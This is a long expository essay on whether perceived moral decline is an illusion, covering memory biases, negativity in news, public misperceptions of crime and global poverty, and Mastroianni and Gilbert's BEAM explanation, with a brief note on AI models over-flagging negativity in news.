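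Violence in America rose steeply after the early 1960s, peaked in the early 1990s and then began the long fall described earlier. Someone born in 1950 may therefore be right that the country has become more violent since their childhood, while someone born in 1985 who says the same may be wrong. Alexander acknowledges the later fall, and says he picked the 1960s because Mastroianni and Gilbert's longest series began then.

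Violence is a poor guide to the behaviour most people have in mind when they talk about moral decline. Mastroianni writes in Experimental History that using homicide to measure everyday morality is like counting nuclear warheads to estimate the number of firecrackers. Very few people commit murder, and their number could halve while everyone else became ruder.

Helping is closer to what people mean by morality, and in American surveys it has changed fairly little. Respondents say they give blood, give money to people living on the street and give up their seats about as often as before. These survey questions are the most useful because they are about ordinary, clearly described acts of kindness, but most are recent and they rely on self-reports.

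There is much less evidence about whether honesty has declined, although it is one of the first things people say has. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't test it, because a player can be selfish without lying, and neither do questions about carrying a stranger's shopping. Opinions about other people's honesty are hard to compare over time because the standard people judge by may change. Researchers can test honesty directly by leaving wallets in public places and counting how many are returned, but a single count only measures honesty at that time. To measure a decline, they would have to repeat the test with the same kind of wallet in the same places several decades later.

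## How memory favours the past

If people are about as kind as they used to be, those who see a decline must be rating the past more highly than people rated it at the time. Memory is an obvious possible cause. Psychologists have found several ways in which people's memories of their own lives grow more pleasant, but nearly all of this research is about things like holidays and quarrels rather than how strangers behaved.

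### Rosy retrospection

Rosy retrospection, in the strict sense used so far, means rating an event higher afterwards than during it. Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Writing to your past-self can make you feel better* (2024) defines it as a tendency to evaluate past events more favourably than present ones. That definition also covers people who accurately remember a better past, so fitting it doesn't show that someone's memory is wrong.

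Of the trips that Mitchell and colleagues studied, the bicycle tour shows most clearly how memory differs from experience. Only 5% of the cyclists expected to be disappointed, but 61% said during the trip that they were. As little as a week afterwards, only 11% remembered being disappointed, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Vacation*. Jarrett (2011) explains in *Wish you were here?* that the travellers' diaries were full of small let-downs and distractions, which they forgot soon after getting home. Most had also enjoyed themselves at the time, and their memories exaggerated that enjoyment.

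Other studies have found different patterns. Jarrett describes a study from 2003 in which students later remembered both their good and bad feelings during spring break as stronger than they had reported at the time. In *Memorable meals* (2021), people rated their enjoyment of what they ate over eight days at 80.4 on average. They remembered it as 75.4 when the eight days ended and as 79.3 four weeks later, so their memories improved with time, but only to about the level of the original ratings. Swiss pupils aged about 12 remembered their school week as better than they had rated it, but at about 15 the same pupils remembered it as worse.

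*Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* (2018) notes that people tend to overestimate both their good and bad past feelings, and typically overestimate the bad ones more. If that is the usual pattern, memory should make the past look worse than it was.

The kind of event may explain some of the disagreement. According to Psychology in Action's *Seeing the World Through a Rosy-Colored Lens*, rosy retrospection is more likely when an event is pleasant and involves no important decisions, and when the person takes part in it and controls it. A holiday meets most of these conditions, while a news report about a fraud meets almost none.

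There is no agreed explanation for why memory favours the past. Blečić, Kuester and Rupertus (2024), in *Construal Level Theory and its Role in Shaping Negative Affective Expectations*, proposed that people think of an event more abstractly as it becomes more distant, which would leave out details such as delays and blisters. But they found that this does not hold for events that people expect to be bad.

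### The fading affect bias

Bad feelings attached to memories tend to fade faster than good ones, a pattern called the fading affect bias. Walker, Skowronski and Thompson, in *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!* (2003), review the diary studies that provide much of the evidence. Participants write down unusual events as they happen and rate each one from −3 (extremely unpleasant) to +3 (extremely pleasant). Months or years later, they rate how the same events feel now. If a rating moves from −3 or +3 to 0, the feeling has faded by three points. The bias is the average fade for unpleasant events minus the average fade for pleasant ones.

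In three such experiments, with gaps of three and a half months, one year and four and a half years, feelings about unpleasant events faded more than feelings about pleasant ones. Both kinds of feeling were equally strong at first, so initial intensity does not explain the difference. *Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias* (2026) summarises research showing that the bias appears within 12 hours of an event, stays the same for three months and then grows.

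Instead of using diaries, many researchers ask people to rate from memory both how an event felt at the time and how it feels now. This is quicker, but people may misremember the first feeling. *Thinking about negative life events as a mediator* (2019) replies that researchers have found the bias in several cultures, using diaries, experiments and retrospective ratings. Hoehne and Zimprich (2025) also found evidence of the bias in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, where they asked people directly whether the feeling attached to a memory had weakened, strengthened, stayed the same or switched between good and bad.

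A single scale from −3 to +3 also simplifies what people feel. *Predicting the likelihood and amount of fading, fixed, flourishing, and flexible* (2024) points out that the same event can be moderately pleasant and slightly unpleasant at once. Someone's rating of a wedding may rise from +1 to +2 because their distress over an argument there has faded, even if their pleasure in the day hasn't grown.

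### Whether fading makes the past look better

Good feelings fade too, and most people have more good events to remember than bad ones. Walker and colleagues report that 229 diarists recorded 23,202 events, of which on average 59.5% were pleasant and 25.8% unpleasant. The fading of good feelings about so many events lowers the average pleasantness of what people remember.

Suppose that pleasant events make up a share *p* of all events and lose *a* points of intensity on average, while unpleasant events make up a share *u* and lose *b* points. The average feeling about the past then changes by *ub* − *pa*, so it improves only if *b*/*a* is greater than *p*/*u*. For the diarists, *p*/*u* is 59.5/25.8, or about 2.3. If pleasant events lost half a point, unpleasant ones would have to lose more than about 1.15 points for the past as a whole to feel better than it did at the time. If unpleasant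 events lost less than that but still more than half a point, there would be a fading affect bias, but the past as a whole would feel less pleasant than it did at the time.

Memory can favour the past even if good and bad feelings fade equally fast, provided most of the events were bad. Someone who hears of two nasty acts by strangers for every kind one would come to feel better about those strangers over time, because there is more bad feeling to fade.

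A feeling can also fade without the memory becoming false. Someone who rates their feelings about a divorce as −3 at the time and 0 now still remembers that it was awful. Walker and colleagues regard the bias as a sign of healthy coping rather than a mistake about the past. It would produce an illusion of decline only if people judged how good the past was by how they feel about it now.

*Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* notes that people who can no longer recall a feeling often reconstruct it from how they see the event now. They are also unlikely to correct for bad feelings fading faster than good ones, because they expect the opposite. Participants in *Time heals all wounds?* (2023) thought that bad feelings would outlast good ones, and that a bad event would feel just as bad a week later.

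### When bad feelings last

The bias is weaker or absent in people with mild depression. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 65 people each recalled six emotional events. Bad feelings had faded more than good ones among the 46 people who were not depressed, but the two had faded equally among the 19 who were mildly depressed. In a second experiment, with 337 students from three student populations, the bias weakened as symptoms of depression increased.

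Anxiety has a similar effect. In three studies, one using diaries, Walker, Yancu and Skowronski (2014), in *Trait anxiety reduces affective fading for both positive and negative autobiographical memories*, found that anxious people had a smaller bias and that both their positive and negative feelings faded less. *A Fading Affect Bias First* (2021) also links stress to a smaller bias, and notes that the bias is larger for events people have talked about, especially when the listener responded.

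These exceptions could help test whether fading causes the belief in moral decline. If it does, depressed and anxious people should see less decline than everyone else. But depression may also lower people's opinion of the present, which would make any decline look steeper and the comparison harder to interpret.

### Memories that flatter the person remembering

People sometimes remember their own past as worse than it was, because this lets them feel that they have improved. In a 1980s experiment, students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as poorer than they had rated them before the course. The course had not raised their grades, so they could believe it had worked only by underrating their earlier skills.

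People also remember themselves as better than they were. Students recall more A grades than they received, and patients recall better medical results than they had, according to *Writing to your past-self can make you feel better*. In the five experiments of *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020), people tended to remember being more generous than they had been, even when they were paid to remember accurately. The error came from those who had given less than they themselves thought fair, and it appeared only when they felt responsible for the decision.

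The two errors are opposites, but both protect people's good opinion of themselves, so they are hard to apply to strangers. People's self-respect doesn't depend on whether others were honest in 2005. And if the error disappears when people don't feel responsible for their own choices, there is little reason to expect it for other people's choices.

### The reminiscence bump

When older adults recall events from across their lives, they remember more from adolescence and early adulthood than from the years on either side. Psychologists call this the reminiscence bump and usually place it between the ages of about 10 and 30. Those years contain many first experiences, such as a first job or a first love, and people draw on them heavily when they describe how they became who they are.

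The reminiscence bump could lead people to place a golden age in their own youth. A woman of 65 who wonders what people used to be like will think of more examples from when she was 20 than from when she was 40, and the bad feelings attached to them have had 45 years to fade. But having more memories of a period makes it look better only if those memories are mostly pleasant. Someone who was bullied throughout school has many memories of that time, but they give no reason to think that people were kinder then.

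The ratings that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected don't fit this explanation well. If the reminiscence bump determined which years people consider best, they should rate the years around their twentieth birthday highest. Respondents instead rated the year of their birth higher. Young adults also perceived the same yearly rate of decline as older adults, even though a 25-year-old is still living through the years that will make up the bump.

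### Nostalgia for times nobody remembers

People can also long for an earlier state of their country or group, which psychologists call collective nostalgia. Often they long for a time before anyone alive can remember. In a bachelor's thesis on nostalgia and mood, Holzmann (2023) calls the longing for a time or place one has never experienced "anemoia" and notes that researchers have paid it little attention.

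A Briton born in 1990 who longs for the 1950s can't be misremembering them, though their picture of the decade may be false. Rosy retrospection requires a rating made at the time, and the fading affect bias requires a feeling from the time, but this person had neither. Their picture comes from what grandparents, filmmakers, teachers and politicians chose to pass on, and so does any error in it. People can't remember the year of their birth either, so memory can't fully explain the high ratings they gave it.

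Nostalgia can also affect how people rate the present. In *This Won't Last Forever* (2020), researchers prompted some participants to feel anticipatory nostalgia, the feeling of missing something before it has ended. These participants enjoyed a pleasant experience less than others did (4.14 against 4.80) and an unpleasant one more (4.07 against 3.31). When people rate an event differently during it and afterwards, the gap may therefore come partly from their state of mind during the event rather than from a change in how they remember it.

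### From private memories to public ones

To test directly whether people remember others as kinder than they seemed at the time, researchers could ask people how kind others are this year, then ask the same people ten years later how kind others were back then. Mastroianni and Gilbert instead had respondents rate several years in one sitting, so they could not compare anyone's memory of 2010 with that person's opinion in 2010. They still make biased memory one half of BEAM ("biased exposure and memory"), their proposed explanation of the illusion, though they acknowledge that their studies do not show that it was the cause.

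The indirect evidence is mixed, and much of it suggests that people remember bad things about others better than good things. In one study, students kept a diary about themselves and another about a friend or relative. They later remembered pleasant events from their own lives better than unpleasant ones, but the reverse was true for the other person's life. Psychology in Action describes a 1979 experiment in which people remembered sentences about someone's unpleasant behaviour better than sentences about desirable or neutral behaviour. However, in *Age-Based Positivity Effects* (2017), young adults learned about experiences that another person of their age expected to have, and recalled 62% of the good ones and 48% of the bad ones. The diary study is probably the better guide to how people remember others' past behaviour, because it tested memory of real events rather than imagined future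 ones, although it covered only people the students knew.

People's memories of public events are less positive than their memories of private ones. In spring 2020, 912 Americans and Britons had a minute at a time to list good or bad events from their own past, and then from their country's. On average, 56% of the personal events were good, but only 43% of the national ones were. The pandemic had just begun, which may have made their answers more negative, but in a smaller group in 2022, the average for national events was also 43%.

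Threats seem to last especially well in public memory. Choi, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked people in 39 societies to name important historical events from living memory. Terrorism dominated the answers in Western societies, while people in many developing countries more often named happier events connected with their nation's founding. Public events also have records that private ones lack. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (2025) reports that in the ten years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people forgot much about how they first heard the news, but news coverage and conversation corrected their mistakes about the attacks themselves.

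People could still remember everyday manners as better than they were. They can remember a bombing as horrific and also think that shop assistants were friendlier that year. Newspapers don't record how friendly shop assistants were, so nothing corrects that impression if it is wrong. The events people recall from a country's past tend to be wars, attacks and disasters, and how they remember those is a poor guide to how they remember their neighbours.

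## Bad news and mistaken beliefs about world trends

People can't observe global poverty trends from where they live, so their beliefs about them come mostly from the news and from each other. The same is largely true of national crime. But governments and researchers count poor people, child deaths and murders, so we can check directly whether the public is right about the trends.

### Poverty, schooling and murder

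In 2017 pollsters working for Gapminder put twelve factual questions about the world, each with three possible answers, to about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries. Gapminder is a Swedish foundation that the physician Hans Rosling helped to set up to spread knowledge of global statistics. One question, quoted by the website HumanProgress, was whether the share of the world's people in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed the same or almost halved over the last two decades. The share had almost halved, but according to the investment newsletter Firstlinks, 5% of Americans chose that answer and 66% said it had almost doubled.

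Those 66% believed in a decline that had not happened. Some other famous quiz results are about beliefs in a level rather than a change. For example, Gapminder's *Fact Question 1* is about the share of girls in low-income countries who finish primary school. Only about 7% of respondents chose the correct answer, 60%, which Gapminder had rounded down from 63.2% to avoid accusations of exaggerating progress.

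The same is true of an earlier test of Rosling's, which StatsChat's *What you do know that ain't so* (2013) describes. Students at the Karolinska Institute, a Swedish medical university, were asked which country in each of five pairs had higher child mortality. The rates differed by at least a factor of two, yet the students averaged fewer than two correct answers, while random guessing would average two and a half. Anyone who assumed that South Korea was worse off than Poland, or Malaysia than Russia, got those pairs wrong. The students seem to have had a picture of the world from before much of Asia caught up.

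For *Perils of Perception* (2025), the polling company Ipsos asked 22,989 people in 30 countries in autumn 2024 whether their country's homicide rate was higher than in 2000, lower or about the same. On average 59% said higher and 16% said lower, and "higher" was the majority answer in 25 countries. Ipsos states that the rate had risen only in Mexico. However, its chart of the actual changes leaves out six countries, including four of the five where people were most likely to report a rise. Chileans were the most likely to say "higher", at 85%, and homicide in Chile climbed steeply between 2018 and 2022, so some of the people who gave that answer were probably right.

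The survey also found that people guessed on average that immigrants make up 24% of their country's population, when the real figure is 11%. This well-known result is weaker evidence of gloom, because people often guess too high when a percentage is small and too low when it is large. In the same survey, Germans guessed that 24% of their population was Muslim (it is about 7%), while people in Türkiye guessed 71% for theirs (it is about 98%). This tendency would lead even someone with no worries about immigration to overestimate the share of immigrants.

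### What it means to score below chance

Each of Gapminder's twelve questions had three possible answers, so a person guessing would get four right on average. The public averaged 2.2. About 37% of guessers would get more than four right, but only 10% of respondents did, and 15% got every question wrong. Gapminder calls this last result almost impossible by guessing. That is a slight exaggeration, since the probability is (2/3)¹², or about 1 in 130. Among 12,000 guessers, roughly 90 would get every question wrong, compared with about 1,800 people in the survey.

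To do this badly, people must hold false beliefs that lead them to wrong answers. Suppose that a share *k* of respondents know the answer, a share *m* hold a false belief that leads them to a wrong one, and the rest guess evenly among the three options. The share who answer correctly is then *k* + (1 − *k* − *m*)/3, which is below a third only if *m* is more than twice *k*. On the schooling question, 7% answered correctly. That would require *m* to be 79% if nobody knew the answer, and higher if anyone did.

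The calculation assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, but they may not. An unsure person might avoid the extremes, and the right answer on schooling was the highest of the three numbers. Avoiding extremes can't explain the poverty question, where most Americans chose "almost doubled", which is as extreme as the correct answer. The false belief may still be vague, since a respondent who has never thought about girls' schooling may just have a general sense that poor countries are in a terrible state.

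These beliefs can change. In earlier Swedish polls, 23% of respondents knew that global poverty had halved. Gapminder (2017) reports that in February 2017 Swedes did better than chance on the poverty trend for the first time. The share who correctly answered a question about vaccination also rose from 8% to 27%, though this is still worse than guessing.

### Why bad news gets attention

Part of the explanation is negativity bias, the tendency to notice, seek out and weigh bad information more than good. In *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) showed BBC news reports to more than 1,100 people in 17 countries while sensors on their fingers recorded sweating and pulse. On average, people reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news, but individuals differed a lot, and some reacted more strongly to good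 news. Sweating shows only that a report has stirred someone, not what they then believe about the world.

Readers also click more often on negatively worded headlines. The website Upworthy used to test headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same article. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headline variations, which visitors had seen some 370 million times and clicked on 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by about 1%. Because the competing headlines led to the same article, the difference came from the wording and not from bad events being more important.

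The 2.3% is a relative increase. Visitors clicked on about 154 of every 10,000 headlines they saw, and one more negative word would raise that to about 158. No reader would notice the difference, but an editor who runs such tests all day and keeps the headlines that get the most clicks will publish gloomier ones, even without wanting to.

### Why slow improvements go unreported

Editors also have more bad events than good ones to choose from. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Galtung and Ruge argued that an event is more likely to become news if it unfolds within the time between one edition and the next. Bad events tend to be quick. An earthquake gives reporters a date, a place and pictures, while a fall in child mortality happens too gradually to be covered on any particular day. The economist Max Roser has pointed out that newspapers could truthfully have reported every morning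 for 25 years that about 137,000 people had left extreme poverty since the day before. This would have been among the biggest stories of the period, but nothing set one day's report apart from the last.

Accurate reports of individual events can also hide a trend. The FBI's latest murder rates work out to about 48 murders a day in the United States in 2024 and about 38 a day in 2025, the largest fall in the murder rate since the bureau's estimates began in 1936. But a television bulletin has room for perhaps two or three murders, so it could have reported just as many in 2025 as in 2024.

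### Whether the news makes people gloomy

People who follow a lot of bad news may be gloomier because of it, or gloomy people may seek it out. Ipsos found that the more time people spend on social media, the more suspicious they are of scientists, elites and elections, but this correlation can't show which explanation is right.

A change in Italian television provides better evidence. Between 2008 and 2012, Italy's regions switched from analogue to digital broadcasting at different times. Viewers gained many new channels and watched less of the old ones, some of which devoted a lot of time to crime. Mastrorocco and Minale (2018), in *News media and crime perceptions*, found that people became less concerned about crime after the switch, mainly older people, who watch the most television. The timetable did not depend on how worried people were, so seeing less crime news probably caused the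 drop in concern. But the study measured how important people thought crime was as an issue, not whether they thought it was rising.

Experiments with social media have found small effects on mood. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid people to stay off one of the two platforms for six weeks before the 2020 American election and compared them with people who stayed off for only the first week. Staying off Facebook for the full six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.04. These effects may not come from avoiding news, since social media contain a great deal else. A person can also feel better without changing their mind about whether the country is in decline.

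AI systems now write some of the news and summarise much more of it. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, estimated that AI had written all or part of about 9% of new articles, but did not test how these affect readers' view of the world. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, tested whether AI models can spot passages in human-written news that exploit readers' biases. Trained annotators found passages that exploit negativity bias in 23 of 50 articles. The six models flagged 39 on average, often because of gloomy words that did not exploit the bias. It is unclear how this would affect AI-written summaries, since a model that overestimates negativity might tone a story down or carry its negativity into the summary.

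The annotators' own count is more useful here. They found passages encouraging belief in decline in only 6 of the 50 articles. The articles covered subjects such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, so they are not a typical sample. But they suggest that even very negative news seldom includes claims that things used to be better. Readers mostly have to infer decline themselves from reports of bad events.

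### Crime in the United States

Gallup's yearly question about national crime provides the best long-term comparison of belief with measurement. Lopez and Graham report that 89% of Americans said in 1992 that crime was higher than a year before, and that this share fell along with crime during the 1990s, to 42% in 2001. After that, pessimism returned even though crime kept falling. The violent crime rate has fallen in all but six years since 1991 and the property crime rate in all but two, according to USAFacts' *Is crime in the US going up or down?* (2026). Yet 2000 and 2001 were the only years between 1989 and 2024 in which most Americans did not tell Gallup that crime had risen.

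The table sets recent answers beside the change in crimes that police recorded, calculated from the FBI's rates per 100,000 people.

| Year | Americans who said national crime had risen | Change in violent crime rate | Change in property crime rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 78% | +5.6% | −7.3% |
| 2022 | 78% | No comparable 2021 figure | No comparable 2021 figure |
| 2023 | 77% | −2.0% | −1.6% |
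| 2024 | 64% | −4.9% | −9.2% |
| 2025 | 49% | −9.7% | −12.8% |
| 2026 | 46% | −10.6% (number of offences, first half of year) | Not yet published |

Gallup does not define "crime", so whether people were right that it had risen in 2020 depends on which crimes they had in mind. Murder had risen, but burglary had not.

Public beliefs about crime in 2022 look more accurate when compared with the survey that asks people about crimes they have suffered. It found 23.5 violent victimisations for every 1,000 people aged 12 or over that year, up from 16.5 in 2021. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Violent victimization unchanged year over year and at prepandemic levels* reports that the rate in 2023 was about the same as in 2022, so neither measure supports the 77% who saw a further rise in 2023. Some kinds of violence stayed high for longer. The Bureau's *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025) puts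 violence by strangers at 7.1 per 1,000 in 2020 and 10.8 in 2024, so people who felt in 2024 that the country had become more dangerous since the start of the pandemic had some reason to.

Both measures fell in 2025. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report a 25% drop in the rate of violent crime other than simple assault and a 19% drop in property crime. Total violence fell from 28.7 to 25.7 per 1,000, but this drop was too small to rule out chance. The FBI's murder rate was 4.1 per 100,000, equal to the rates in 1955 and 1956, the lowest on record. Nearly half of Americans still said that crime had risen.

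Negative news alone can't account for these answers. News outlets presumably favored stories about murder in the 1990s too, when the public did notice the improvement. Lopez and Graham looked at about 7,500 people whom Gallup interviewed between 2009 and 2021 and found that their answers depended partly on experience. For each additional type of crime that someone's household had suffered in the past year, the odds of saying that national crime was up were about 30% higher. The odds were also 30% lower among people who thought it was a good time to find a job, and 55% lower among those who approved of the president. The rate of violent crime in a person's county made no detectable difference once such factors were included. The link with presidential approval could run in either direction, because people may approve of a president because they think crime is falling. But the link with jobs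 suggests that many people answer a question about crime partly from their general sense of how the country is doing.

Party loyalty is a large part of that general sense. Asher counted only 5 of the last 32 years of polling in which the president's supporters were more likely than the other party's to say that crime had risen. A city's reputation seems to matter too. Gallup asked Americans about 16 cities in 2026, and five of the six they considered least safe were on course for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years.

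### Whether the quizzes are fair

In *The One-Sided Worldview of Hans Rosling* (2018), Christian Berggren, a Swedish professor of industrial management, objected to Rosling's choice of evidence. Rosling's book *Factfulness*, which uses Gapminder's questions, has many graphs of bad things declining and good things increasing but, according to Berggren, none of bad things increasing. A pessimist will fail a quiz that covers mostly improving trends, however much they know, but would look very well informed on a quiz about carbon emissions and species loss.

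Gapminder's study partly supports this objection. It originally had a thirteenth question, about what climate experts expect, which 87% of respondents answered correctly. Gapminder left it out of the score because it found no ignorance to correct. The average of 2.2 therefore excludes the only question about a worsening trend, which was also the one people got right. Including it would raise the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still well below the 4.3 that guessing would produce.

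Rosling answered the charge of optimism by saying that things can be both bad and getting better, and he listed climate change and pandemics among the risks that worried him most. Gapminder has also broadened its questions. Its *Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* (2020) includes one about how much of the world's energy comes from coal, oil and gas, and the correct answer, about 81%, is discouraging.

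Poverty had halved, and most people were wrong about it, whatever else Gapminder might have asked. But Berggren's criticism does limit what the total score means. The score can't measure how much people know about the world in general, because Gapminder looked for subjects that people get wrong. The 87% is not proof that people understood the climate either, since someone who expects everything to get worse would have chosen the same answer. A fairer quiz would include equal numbers of improving and worsening trends and check whether people can tell them apart.

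### Trends that have turned for the worse

Such a quiz would be easier to write now than in 2017, because several long-term improvements have stalled or reversed. The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers* report (2025) projected that the number of children dying before age five would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. One reason is that rich countries have cut aid. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported that aid fell by 7.1% in real terms in 2024, after five years of growth, and forecast a further fall of 9% to 17% in 2025.

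Armed conflict has also increased, and democracy has declined. The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in the world at the end of that year. Autocracies had not been in the majority for more than twenty years.

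None of this makes the answers people gave in 2017 correct, because most of it happened later. People who say today that the world has become more violent or less democratic have much better evidence, at least about the last few years. Whether child deaths have risen or fallen depends on the period. The 2025 figure of 4.8 million is less than half the number in 2000, but probably higher than the number in 2024.

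## Why people see moral decline: rival explanations

Bad news can explain why people think poorly of their contemporaries, but not why they think earlier generations were better, since there was bad news about those generations too. The Prindle Institute (2023), an American ethics centre, points out that people have stories about moral progress and moral decline, but none about morality staying the same. That might explain why few people say "no change", but not why most say morality has declined.

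### How BEAM works

Mastroianni and Gilbert's theory of biased exposure and memory (BEAM) combines two biases. People hear more about the bad things others do than the good, so the present looks bad. Over time they forget more of the bad than the good, or the bad stops upsetting them, so the past looks better than it did at the time.

Suppose good and bad acts have always been equally common, but a woman hears of 60 bad acts for every 40 good ones. To her, the present looks 40% good. Fifteen years later, she remembers 60% of the good acts and 30% of the bad ones. That is 24 good acts and 18 bad, so the past now looks 57% good. She still hears of 60 bad acts for every 40 good ones, so she concludes that behaviour has gone from 57% good to 40% good. If a pollster had asked her about the present both times, she would have said 40% each time. BEAM can therefore produce a belief in decline while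 current ratings stay flat, which is the pattern in the polls.

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows how the mechanism works. In the table, the rates of remembering stay the same while what the woman hears varies.

| Good and bad acts heard of | How good the present looks | Good and bad acts remembered | How good the past looks | Perceived fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 40% | 24 and 18 | 57% | 17 points |
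| 50 and 50 | 50% | 30 and 15 | 67% | 17 points |
| 70 and 30 | 70% | 42 and 9 | 82% | 12 points |
| 90 and 10 | 90% | 54 and 3 | 95% | 5 points |

If people remember good acts twice as well as bad ones, the ratio of good to bad acts in their memory is double the original ratio, so the past looks better in every row of the table. The perceived decline is almost the same size whether people hear about good and bad acts equally often or mostly about bad ones. In this version of BEAM, biased exposure lowers people's opinion of the present, but the perceived decline comes from biased memory alone.

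This relies heavily on the less certain half of the explanation, the claim that people forget bad things faster. Most of the evidence for that claim comes from people's memories of their own lives, not of other people's behaviour. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz, quoted in Axios' *Many people believe morality is declining* (2023), agrees that past threats fade in memory but makes an exception for racism and for horrors such as the Holocaust.

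### People one knows

Most people hear more good than bad about their friends and relatives. In YouGov's 2022 polls, 57% of Americans said that people in general behave selfishly more often than selflessly, but only 25% said this about their own friends and family. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore predicted that the perceived decline would shrink, disappear or reverse when people judged those they knew.

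In study 5a, 283 Americans compared 2005 with 2020, first for people in general and then for everyone in their "personal worlds", such as friends, relatives, colleagues and neighbours. For people in general, they saw an overall fall of 0.36 points on the seven-point scale. The table splits the answers into the two processes described earlier, personal change and replacement.

| Perceived change, 2005 to 2020 | People in general | People the respondent knew |
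|---|---|---|
| The same individuals in both years | −0.15 | +0.23 |
| Younger people of 2020 compared with older people of 2005 | −0.44 | −0.23 |

Respondents thought the people they had known in both 2005 and 2020 had become kinder and more honest. They still rated the younger people they knew in 2020 as less kind and honest than the older people they had known in 2005, but the gap was smaller than for people in general.

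The improvement respondents saw in people they know may have been real. The average respondent was about 39, so about 24 in 2005. Friends of the same age may well have become more considerate between their early twenties and their late thirties. People also lose touch with friends who start treating them badly, so the friends they still have after fifteen years are more likely to be the ones who improved. Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that there may be many reasons why people think differently about those they know, and that BEAM is at best one of them.

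Another weakness is that the researchers excluded more than 40% of the 500 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. When everyone is included, the improvement among acquaintances remains, but the overall decline among people in general is no longer significant. Random clicking would have diluted that decline, but probably not enough to hide it in a sample of 500, which suggests that the excluded people leaned towards reporting improvement.

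### Years before birth

The other prediction was that people would see no decline across years they can't remember. In study 5b, 387 Americans rated people at five points in time. The average rating was 5.05 for people 40 years before the respondent's birth, 5.14 for 20 years before it, 5.13 for the year of birth, 4.96 for the year the respondent turned 20, and 4.27 for 2021. Ratings were level before birth and fell afterwards. Most of the decline came in years that respondents could remember as adults, with ratings falling about three times as fast per year after age 20 as between birth and 20.

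In *Are people less moral than they used to be?*, Handley-Miner and Travis M. (2024) repeated Mastroianni and Gilbert's study with 533 people for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and bias. Morality ratings again fell over respondents' lifetimes and were flat for the years before their birth. Mastroianni and Gilbert could not tell whether respondents saw a slight improvement between 40 and 20 years before their birth, but in the larger sample the ratings for those two dates were the same.

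Older people again reported more decline than younger people in the original study, but age made no significant difference in the replication. Mastroianni writes in Experimental History that BEAM predicts more perceived decline over longer periods, so the replication result counts slightly against BEAM, unless most of the forgetting happens in the first few years.

The flat ratings for the years before birth are also harder for BEAM to explain than they look. Respondents saw no decline between 40 years before their birth and the year they were born, but they rated morality at both dates far higher than in 2021, although they could remember neither date. Mastroianni doubts that stories and old television programmes create the illusion, because people also see decline over the last few years. But people have to rely almost entirely on stories to judge the years before they were born.

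### Why acquaintances seem to improve

A simple count of remembered acts can't explain the improvement in study 5a. Someone who hears of 70 good acts by friends for every 30 bad ones would think their friends had gone from 82% good to 70% good. This decline is smaller than the one for strangers, but no mixture of good and bad acts would turn it into an improvement.

In their supplement, Mastroianni and Gilbert derive both predictions, including the possible reversal, from a mathematical model of BEAM. To produce a reversal, the model must do more than compare the shares of good acts that people remember. One way to get a reversal is to suppose that people judge a period by the total feeling it has left them with. Suppose each good act counts as +1, each bad act as −1 and each forgotten act as 0, and that after fifteen years people remember 60% of good acts and 30% of bad ones. If a person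 hears of 70 good acts and 30 bad ones by friends, the present scores +40 and the past +33, so friends seem to have improved. If the person hears of 40 good acts and 60 bad ones by strangers, the present scores −20 and the past +6, so strangers seem to have got worse. At these rates, people see improvement instead of decline once good acts make up more than about 64% of what they hear.

Judging by total feeling also changes the effect of each bias. Suppose people forget good and bad acts equally fast, so that half of each remain. The score for strangers goes from −20 when the acts were fresh to −10 in memory, and the score for friends goes from +40 to +20. Forgetting moves both scores closer to zero, so strangers of the past still look better than strangers today and friends still seem to have improved, even though people remember good acts no better than bad ones.

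That would fit study 5b quite well. If people assume that strangers are fairly decent unless they hear otherwise, they should rate years they know nothing about highly, the present low, and years they half remember somewhere in between. The ratings of 5.1 for the years before birth, 4.96 for age 20 and 4.27 for the present follow that order. If so, biased exposure and ordinary forgetting would be enough to explain the perceived decline, and the doubtful evidence about how people remember strangers would matter less. But nobody has shown that people judge an era this way.

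It might also help explain why people see progress on some subjects. Axios mentions work by the psychologist Jennifer Richeson showing that Americans overestimate the country's progress towards racial economic equality. The law professor Greg Mitchell thinks that enough attention to a subject can overcome people's pessimism about it. If people hear a lot about success in one area, the present could look better than a past they have half forgotten.

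Mastroianni and Gilbert write that the illusion probably has several causes and that nobody can say which of them produced it in their studies. They write that the two tests only make BEAM a "viable candidate for future research". Neither test measured what respondents had heard about other people or what they had forgotten.

### Standards learned in youth

Alexander's rival explanation, in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, is that people keep judging by the moral standards they grew up with. As values change, people who no longer share those standards stop trying to meet them. Someone born in 1940 could complain about less churchgoing, more premarital sex, a rise in the share of working-age men outside the labour force from 3% to 12%, and a rise in marijuana use from 4% to 49%. Someone born in 1990 might one day complain just as sincerely about changes that nobody has thought of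 yet.

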